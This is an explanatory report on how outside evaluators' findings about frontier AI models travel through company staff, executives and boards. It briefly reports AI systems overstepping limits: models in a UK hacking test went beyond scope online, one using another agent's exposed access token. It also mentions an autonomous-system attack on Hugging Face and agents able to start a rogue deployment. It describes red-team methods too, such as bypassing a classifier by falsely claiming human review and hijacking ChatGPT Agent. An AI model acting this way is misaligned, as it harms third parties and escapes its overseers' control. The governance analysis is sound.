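# How external evaluators' findings reach frontier AI company boards and risk committees

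## Who tests frontier AI models and who governs the companies that build them

Frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others) train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models themselves and also let outsiders test them. An external evaluator is a private organisation or government institute that tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims from outside the company. Its findings may be that a model has a dangerous capability, that a safeguard fails, or that the evidence does not support one of the company's safety claims.

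Each company also has a board of directors that oversees the executives and can replace them. Evaluators mostly deal with researchers, while directors mostly hear from executives, so a finding usually has to pass from researchers to executives before it reaches the board.

### What an evaluator does

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, divides outside testing by purpose. An evaluator may confirm the company's own work by re-running its tests, reviewing their design or checking that the conclusions follow from the results. For example, if a developer reports that a model falls just short of a danger threshold, an evaluator can repeat the tests behind that result. An evaluator may also use its own methods to look for what the company missed, which includes attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would. Or it may provide skills that the company's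 staff lack, such as biosecurity or offensive hacking.

The purpose of an outside expert's work affects who should see the results. When the expert is helping a team build a better biology test, the team is the natural reader. But when the expert is judging the team's test and concludes that it was badly designed, it would be odd for only the team to see that conclusion.

One such review went smoothly when OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious actor could achieve, and asked outsiders to criticise the method. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company changed the procedure after the review, recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. OpenAI did not say who inside the company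 made those choices.

In autumn 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. AI that builds better AI could improve faster than people can supervise it, and Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions that must both be met. Capabilities must be progressing, or look set to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation rather than extra computing power must plausibly explain the difference.

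Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August risk report and much other non-public data. One result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which AP (2026) summarized as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published report as evidence that Anthropic had already passed that threshold.

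So METR and Anthropic agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether the company had crossed a threshold it had set for itself. A director might well want to hear about that disagreement from someone other than the executives responsible for the risk report.

A finding can also concern a company's argument that its models are safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very low catastrophic risk through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding is milder than it may sound, because a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, but it bears directly on the competence of whoever wrote the argument. METR (2026) later issued an updated review and expected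 Anthropic to revise the public report to match, so the finding plainly reached the people who could rewrite the text.

Other private evaluators specialise in different areas. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model covertly working against its developers. Its *Scheming research* includes July 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Irregular assesses whether models can help with cyberattacks, and SecureBio has a test of virology skills. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation, while Goodfire analyses models' internal workings.

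Two government institutes, neither of them a regulator, do comparable work: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Governments have an advantage in classified subjects, where the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may lack both data and expertise.

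The timing of tests limits what any of these bodies can change. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. A serious finding at that point calls for delaying the release, which few people in a company can order.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and can look at a model during training, are meant to fix this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presents the pilot as honouring the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six US companies signed in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry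 it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under such terms, evaluators learn what is going on largely from people the company has chosen, and they will struggle to find out what happened to a finding after they delivered it.

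### Who is who inside the company

Inside the company, evaluation teams test each new model for dangerous capabilities and, if they find any, test whether the safeguards hold. Product teams work toward a launch date for the same model. One or more executives are responsible for safety, usually with a group that reviews the test results and recommends for or against release. All of them work for the chief executive, who decides when the safety and product teams disagree.

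Directors appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions, but they do not run the company and depend heavily on papers that management prepares. Boards hand detailed work to committees. A listed company's financial auditor reports to an audit committee of independent directors. Some boards also have a risk committee; OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic also has a body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of the company's risk report. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

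An internal audit team, which is sometimes outsourced, checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board as well as to management. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal audit would operate at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose a plan for the board to approve, and the auditors would then examine the models, the systems around them (access controls, monitoring, protection of the model weights) or the company's governance. An audit of governance would cover release decisions, escalation and board oversight, so it could check whether bad news reaches senior managers and the board. External evaluators seldom examine governance, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers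 extended beyond narrow technical claims to the organisation itself.

Large companies in other industries describe this division of work with the three lines model. The first line manages the risk directly and consists of the people who build and ship the product, and their managers. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists who monitor and challenge the first line but still answer to management. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance that the other two are working. An AI company's evaluation team is hard to place, since it helps prepare a model for release and also judges whether the model is ready. External evaluators are outside all three lines. The company's own staff typically engage them, decide what they may examine and receive the report. An evaluator can therefore be more independent of the company than internal audit is, but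 lack the direct access to the board that internal audit has by design.

### The route of a finding

A finding that gets from an external evaluator to the board passes through six parties. Companies merge or skip some steps, and each party's exact powers depend on the company's rules, but the order follows from who works for whom.

1. The evaluator reaches a conclusion. Nobody at the company need know yet. The evaluator can delay nothing and overrule nobody. Its leverage is whatever right to publish its contract leaves it, plus the company's wish to have a credible outsider vouch for the model.
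2. A contact in the company's evaluation team receives the finding. The company now has it, though perhaps only a handful of staff have read it. They can dispute the method, ask for another run, fix the problem or pass it up. They can rarely stop a release on their own authority, and the finding may be a criticism of their own tests.
3. The internal safety group weighs the finding against the company's thresholds and the rest of the evidence. Safety executives now know. They can reject the evaluation team's reading of it and recommend a delay. Unless the company has given them a veto, it remains a recommendation.
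4. The chief executive decides. He or she can hold the model back, or release it over the safety group's objection, and nobody lower down can reverse either choice. The chief executive also has a large say in what the directors get to read.
5. A board committee considers the finding. Its independent members do not owe their jobs to the chief executive, as the staff at steps 2 and 3 do. Some committees can hold up a release themselves, as OpenAI's can; others can only question the executives and advise the rest of the board.
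6. The full board takes it up. The directors together can order a delay, overrule the chief executive and, if it comes to that, appoint a new one. Above them are only those who elect the directors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week pilot that closely follow this escalation ladder. A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If that fails, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings whether or not there is a dispute, so management cannot filter them. These terms have yet to be put into practice, since the work was due to begin only in early December 2026.

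Goodfire joined the same programme on different terms. In the announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI names "internal OpenAI researchers" as the primary audience for Goodfire's assessments and expects them to use the findings to make safety improvements. This is step 2, and it is probably the right place to stop for a bug in a training run, because researchers, unlike directors, can fix it.

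The harder cases are findings that staff cannot act on without delaying a product, that they think are wrong, or that make them look bad. Such findings may reach only the staff whose work they criticise, and not the people who oversee those staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. Even an evaluator given every log and checkpoint it asked for could end up delivering its conclusions to someone with no power over the release.

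### Publishing, and telling a regulator, management or directors

A company can publish a finding, share it with the government, or present it to its board without doing the other two, so a finding that is public or known to the government may not have reached the board.

Anyone can read a published finding, but often only in a version the company has cleared. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still state its broadest conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. A director who read only the published report would have known what METR concluded but would have had much less evidence to judge it by than the staff who supplied that evidence.

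A regulator that receives a finding has legal power over the company. It may act on the finding, ask questions or file it, and it does not have to contact any director. CAISI and AISI are not regulators, so a result that reaches only them has not reached an authority with that power.

A private report goes to management by default. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A company could complete this process without any of its directors reading the private report.

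Evaluators can report a finding to directors, who can overrule the chief executive, without making it public. Directors already owe the company confidentiality, so the usual reason for redaction, keeping secrets from competitors, applies much less to them. Under the Transluce agreement, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee receives the findings in full.

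## Who receives the results when a government institute tests a model

CAISI and AISI can test a model before its release only when the developer lets them. Both give their results to the developer and share some with other parts of government. Their published terms roughly describe what access they get and when, but it is much harder to find out who at the company receives their findings.

### The US agreements

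In August 2024 CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the institute, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would get major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its UK counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda "non-legally binding", and OpenAI called them "voluntary" in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

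CAISI has since renegotiated these agreements and, in May 2026, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can measure what a model could do for an attacker. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

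NIST described the agreements in these announcements but did not reproduce their text. The descriptions leave out who at the company must receive a finding, how quickly, and whether CAISI may publish over the company's objection. NIST did list purposes for sharing information, including voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities. Engineers can improve the products and officials can learn about the capabilities without any director hearing about the results.

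### The unpublished White House framework

The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) added a second testing arrangement, limited to hacking abilities. It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring those abilities. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer such a model for up to 30 days of government access before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

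Under the order, agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a company learns about its own model. The only directors the order mentions are heads of government agencies, not members of company boards.

Someone at a company who did receive an assessment would have trouble checking it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which would leave the final decision with the agencies.

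The administration finished the detailed framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. A White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). But Stan (2026) wrote a month later, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the big developers had read it.

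The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and obtained 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* to have revealed the framework's contents only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot see any rule the framework may contain about who at a company receives the results.

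### The UK institute's terms

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has published more about how it works. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised that the institute would share findings, where appropriate, with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. Its main audience is the state. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* states that its mission is to equip governments with an understanding of how safe frontier systems are.

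The AI Safety Institute (2024) says it aims to publish a selection of its evaluation results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security material. It gives companies feedback without vouching for its accuracy, and takes no responsibility for their release decisions. This caution is sensible in a young science, but it also gives an executive who dislikes a finding an easy reason not to pass it on to the board.

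These terms are general, and less is public about the arrangements with individual companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations" and gives no reporting terms for either.

### A joint test before release: OpenAI's o1

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Each ran its own tests, which together covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Staff had access to the model for a limited period, in which they ran trial versions of the tests, corrected faults in the prompts and environments, ran the full set, fixed more bugs, and ran everything again.

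US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 challenges from hacking competitions when it had ten attempts at each, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved 79% of the UK institute's own "technical non-expert" challenges, against 90% for the best comparison model. Experts from two other agencies, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, are publicly known to have read transcripts of the US hacking tests.

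The institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release, but the introduction to their report doesn't specify who at the company received them. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. A director who received the findings would therefore have needed someone, probably an executive, to explain what they meant for the launch.

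OpenAI noted in its system card for o1, the safety report it published with the model, that the two institutes had run tests but that the results were "not included in this report". The institutes published the results themselves, but they may not always be free to do so. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, OpenAI listed both institutes among its testers and said that results from before a release are under a nondisclosure agreement or need prior approval.

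### Flaws that engineers could fix

Tests of safeguards produce a different sort of finding, because the company can fix the weaknesses testers find. In July 2025 CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked it after release.

CAISI found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent and at first thought neither was exploitable. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI immediately reported the attacks to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

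Over the same summer, AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. AISI met OpenAI's teams about once a week, sometimes working directly with technical staff, and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with product fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training for the classifiers that detect misuse. AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

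Anthropic had a similar experience with its classifiers, which are meant to block attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Government testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. They also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked across many harmful requests, and Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of fixing only that flaw. The two sides were in daily contact at critical phases. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company's "technical team" used the findings but doesn't say how long repairs took.

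Neither company's account mentions directors, and the institutes do not supply that information either. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) contains no specific findings and refers readers to the companies' blog posts, as does AISI's matching statement. The detailed public record of the government testers' findings therefore comes from the companies they tested.

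OpenAI has said a little more about who sees test results internally. In its report for the G7 process, it gave "model developers, product teams, risk reviewers" as examples of the people who review them. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee but covers the institutes' tests in a separate passage and doesn't connect the two.

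The committee may well see government results in the papers it gets before a major release. Telling the engineers about the ChatGPT Agent flaws first was obviously right, and ChatGPT Agent was already out, so there was no launch to delay. A director might still want to know afterwards that government testers had broken into the product.

### An incident that took six days to report

On 25 July 2026, AISI began a routine hacking evaluation of models from OpenAI and another developer, with internet access switched on and some safeguards off. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, and OpenAI (2026) published an account the next day.

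AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed online. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, though there is no evidence that anyone's system connected to it.

Six days was a long time for OpenAI to wait to learn that its model had misbehaved on the open internet, though AISI had already stopped the activity and had 19 events to work through. AISI was also investigating its own test, because it had not told the models how they could and could not use the internet. OpenAI did not say who at the company was notified or whether any director heard about it, but it promised to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" for outside testing.

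### When a director may not be allowed to read the finding

Some government findings may be classified, a difficulty that seldom arises with private evaluators' findings. The UK government argued when it founded AISI that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. For example, to learn whether a model can help build a weapon, testers may need to compare its answers with secret information about how such weapons work. The results can then be as sensitive as the secret information, because reporting which answers the model got right confirms those answers.

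In the United States, a person must generally have both a security clearance and a need to know to read classified information, and a seat on a company's board confers neither. US industrial security rules require certain senior officials of a defence contractor to hold clearances, and allow the board to formally exclude other directors from classified material. Excluding directors is tolerable when the secret is a missile design and they are mostly judging costs and deadlines, but at a frontier AI company the classified material could contain the reason not to release the product.

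Neither the executive order nor NIST's May 2026 announcement deals with directors' clearances. The restriction could also mean that a finding bypasses an uncleared evaluation team and goes straight to a few cleared engineers or executives. A cleared executive could tell the board that the government had found a serious problem, but the directors would have to take the executive's word for how serious it was. Having one cleared director would help, but that director could not share the details with the others before a vote.

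An unclassified summary written by the testers for the board would avoid much of this problem. Directors need to know how serious an attack is and whether the testers think the company has fixed the vulnerability, but not how the attack works.

Anyone can read the findings described above, such as the o1 scores and the ChatGPT Agent flaws, without a clearance, because the institutes or the companies have published them.

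### An adviser compared with a supervisor

CAISI and AISI are not regulators, so unlike bank examiners, they have no power to demand a company's records or put findings in front of its board. If OpenAI had left the ChatGPT Agent flaws unfixed, CAISI's main recourse would have been to warn the rest of the government.

Government institutes may get more access to companies' models and internal information because they only advise. OpenAI gave AISI models with certain guardrails removed, showed it the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors and stopped the company's system from banning the testers' accounts. Anthropic handed over documents listing known vulnerabilities. Companies might share less with a body that could punish them for what it found. A supervisor could demand the same material by law, but it would have to know what to ask for.

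Voluntary access can stop for reasons unrelated to a model's safety. The Trump administration at one point asked US developers not to share new models with AISI before release. It has since reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While the request was in effect, a developer that complied would have had no AISI findings to show its board before a launch.

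## What private evaluators' contracts say about reporting and publication

A private evaluator has no government backing, so its agreement with the company largely determines what it may do with a finding. If the agreement names only the company as the recipient, the staff who receive the results decide who else at the company sees them. A confidentiality clause limits whom the evaluator may tell outside it.

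Companies usually see a report before the public does, but their rights over it vary. A company with a right of approval can stop publication altogether. A right of redaction lets it remove particular facts while the evaluator keeps its conclusions. A company that gets only advance notice can point out mistakes, but the evaluator decides whether to change the report. Agreements may also give the company time to fix a problem before publication, set the evaluator's pay, and restrict which employees the evaluator may talk to. This last restriction matters because evaluators often learn from staff where to look.

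### Ordinary testing before a release

In ordinary testing, outsiders examine a model before its launch and the company summarises their results in its system card. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts for such work. Evaluators sign nondisclosure agreements in return for access to early versions of a model, sometimes with safeguards removed or with its written reasoning visible.

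One contract excerpt lets the evaluator use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication if it first submits the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". The evaluator also may not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. That information includes the output of any unreleased model, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so the evaluator needs permission to publish either its findings or the clause that restricts them.

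OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports to protect confidential information and check facts, but the clause it published does not limit the review to those grounds. Under that wording, an executive could block an accurate but embarrassing report by withholding approval. OpenAI does let evaluators publish, and it cites reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1, all published after its review.

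Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is looser. Confidentiality lapses after two years except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial results without approval if the results come from the version OpenAI released publicly. If an evaluator finds that an early version of a model cheats on tests and OpenAI retrains the model before launch, the evaluator can publish what it finds in the launched version but needs approval to describe the earlier one. If OpenAI only uses the model internally, the evaluator needs approval to publish any results until the two years are up.

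It is awkward for the contract to be strictest about internal use. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise there, often long before a release. A report to directors may be the only way for findings about internal use to reach anyone who can overrule management.

The excerpts don't name a recipient for the findings. They require the evaluator to use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI and not to disclose it to "others". It is unclear whether "others" includes OpenAI's own directors, so a small nonprofit would probably not risk writing to one.

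OpenAI also controls much of what the public reads about evaluators' findings. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It therefore decides whether to include a finding and how to word any summary of it. A director who relied on the system card would be reading management's account of the evaluator's conclusions.

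OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidising their use of its models, though some decline payment. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but OpenAI still chooses whom to invite for future assessments.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained more freedom for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

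Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote private reports for the companies before they approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It assessed the companies rather than single models, and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically instead of before each launch. Directors are a natural audience for such findings, because a weakness in how a company monitors its own agents is a management problem as well as an engineering one.

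The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

The companies still controlled much of the evidence. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported key claims were removed without a note. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, which is better than having to trust the companies.

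Any company could also withdraw, without the public learning that it had taken part, until it approved the release of its non-public information. The private report came before that approval, so a company could in principle withdraw after reading a damning report. The four named companies stayed, but the public report would not have had to mention a fifth that dropped out.

METR said it accepted this because its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this reliance affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as any careful author might. The lack of comparisons seems the larger loss, since a director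 would want to know whether a competitor monitors its agents better.

A right to publish without approval means executives can't count on the main conclusion staying private, but it doesn't ensure that a director sees the private report.

### Embedded work at Anthropic

METR's embedded work at Anthropic began informally, when an Anthropic staff member started a collaboration in which METR tested the company's defences from the inside. The work was separate from METR's Frontier Risk Report, but METR first published some of the findings there. Anthropic later pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Mowshowitz credits this with prompting OpenAI to promise the same.

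The assessment of AI research acceleration that METR published in November 2026 gives some idea of what such an evaluator can do with its findings. Anthropic redacted the report heavily, but the main finding still became public. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

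### OpenAI's principles for outside assessors

OpenAI's embedded programme followed an attack by the company's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Apollo Research argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

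Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessment and seven principles for how assessors should work, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that much of the document is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether the team followed the conditions attached to it, and whether training rewards deception. If assessors find that a team ignored those conditions, its staff are a poor choice to read the finding first, because it concerns their own conduct.

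Under the principles, AI companies would get time to address findings before publication and could request redactions. Computer security researchers similarly report a flaw privately and wait for the repair before publishing, so that attackers can't use it in the meantime. Waiting makes sense when the finding is a method of bypassing a safeguard. The reason for it is weaker when the finding is that a safety case doesn't support its conclusion, because there may be nothing for an attacker to exploit. In either case, delaying publication is no reason to delay telling directors, because a private report to them doesn't reveal the finding to attackers.

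### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its embedded pilot on 16 November. The four organisations in it get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, which can include unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and plans two public reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This improves on the 2025 contract wording, which did not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. The limit is harder to apply when a fact is both confidential and embarrassing, as most interesting facts will be.

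Apollo Research can also tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this agreement an essential part of the pilot. If OpenAI redacts the evidence for a worrying conclusion, Apollo can at least tell the public that the evidence exists and that OpenAI withheld it.

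METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. It is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce has editorial control of its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions and the report cannot include results about internal-only models. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI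 refused.

### Who settles a dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI lists oversight and dispute resolution among the protocols for the whole programme, so all four assessors probably have some way to appeal. Transluce has published its appeal route, which goes from its contact at OpenAI to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee.

An assessor can therefore reach directors, which the 2025 contract excerpts did not provide for, but it gets only a hearing. Transluce's terms do not mention a neutral arbitrator or guarantee that the committee will rule on a dispute, and OpenAI decides whether to grant additional access. The committee is independent of management, but it is not independent of OpenAI because it is part of the company's board.

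The pilot also lasts only six weeks. If the contact, the executives and the committee each took a week to consider a request for more access, half the pilot would pass before Transluce had an answer.

The promise that the committee will get Transluce's unredacted findings is probably worth more than a hearing, but two unstated details could still weaken it. Transluce has not said when the committee will get the findings, and a serious problem discovered in the second week should not wait for a final report. It also hasn't said who will deliver them. If OpenAI staff forward the findings instead of Transluce sending them directly, the staff could add a covering note that plays down the problems.

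### Access to staff and the dispute over scope

The programme's critics mostly complained about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees show outside researchers their blind spots. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

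OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to talk to staff who are not on the approved list. Ahmad added that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) made a similar point about outside assessment generally, and noted that member companies often differ in their approach. But the November terms fell short of the standard Altman had set in September.

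Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the shutdown. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

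This rule has a decent rationale, since people misremember things and a casual remark is weak evidence. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what Apollo heard, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who said it. Employees who realise this may say less. As Apollo describes the rule, it covers only publication, so it should not stop Apollo from taking the engineer's remark to a director if Apollo can reach one.

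By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing over the scope of Apollo's assignment. The announced plan had been to examine training, safety tests and internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called his claim a mischaracterisation.

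If Meinke is right, Apollo may finish the pilot unable to say whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A director could then hear that outside experts had found no such attempts, without learning that they had barely been able to look. Meinke complained on social media, which suggests that the right to discuss such limits publicly gives an assessor leverage, at least with a company that dislikes bad publicity.

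### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also learn things and get their findings noticed through informal contact with people inside the company. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact for it.

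OpenAI said the three dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. But Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

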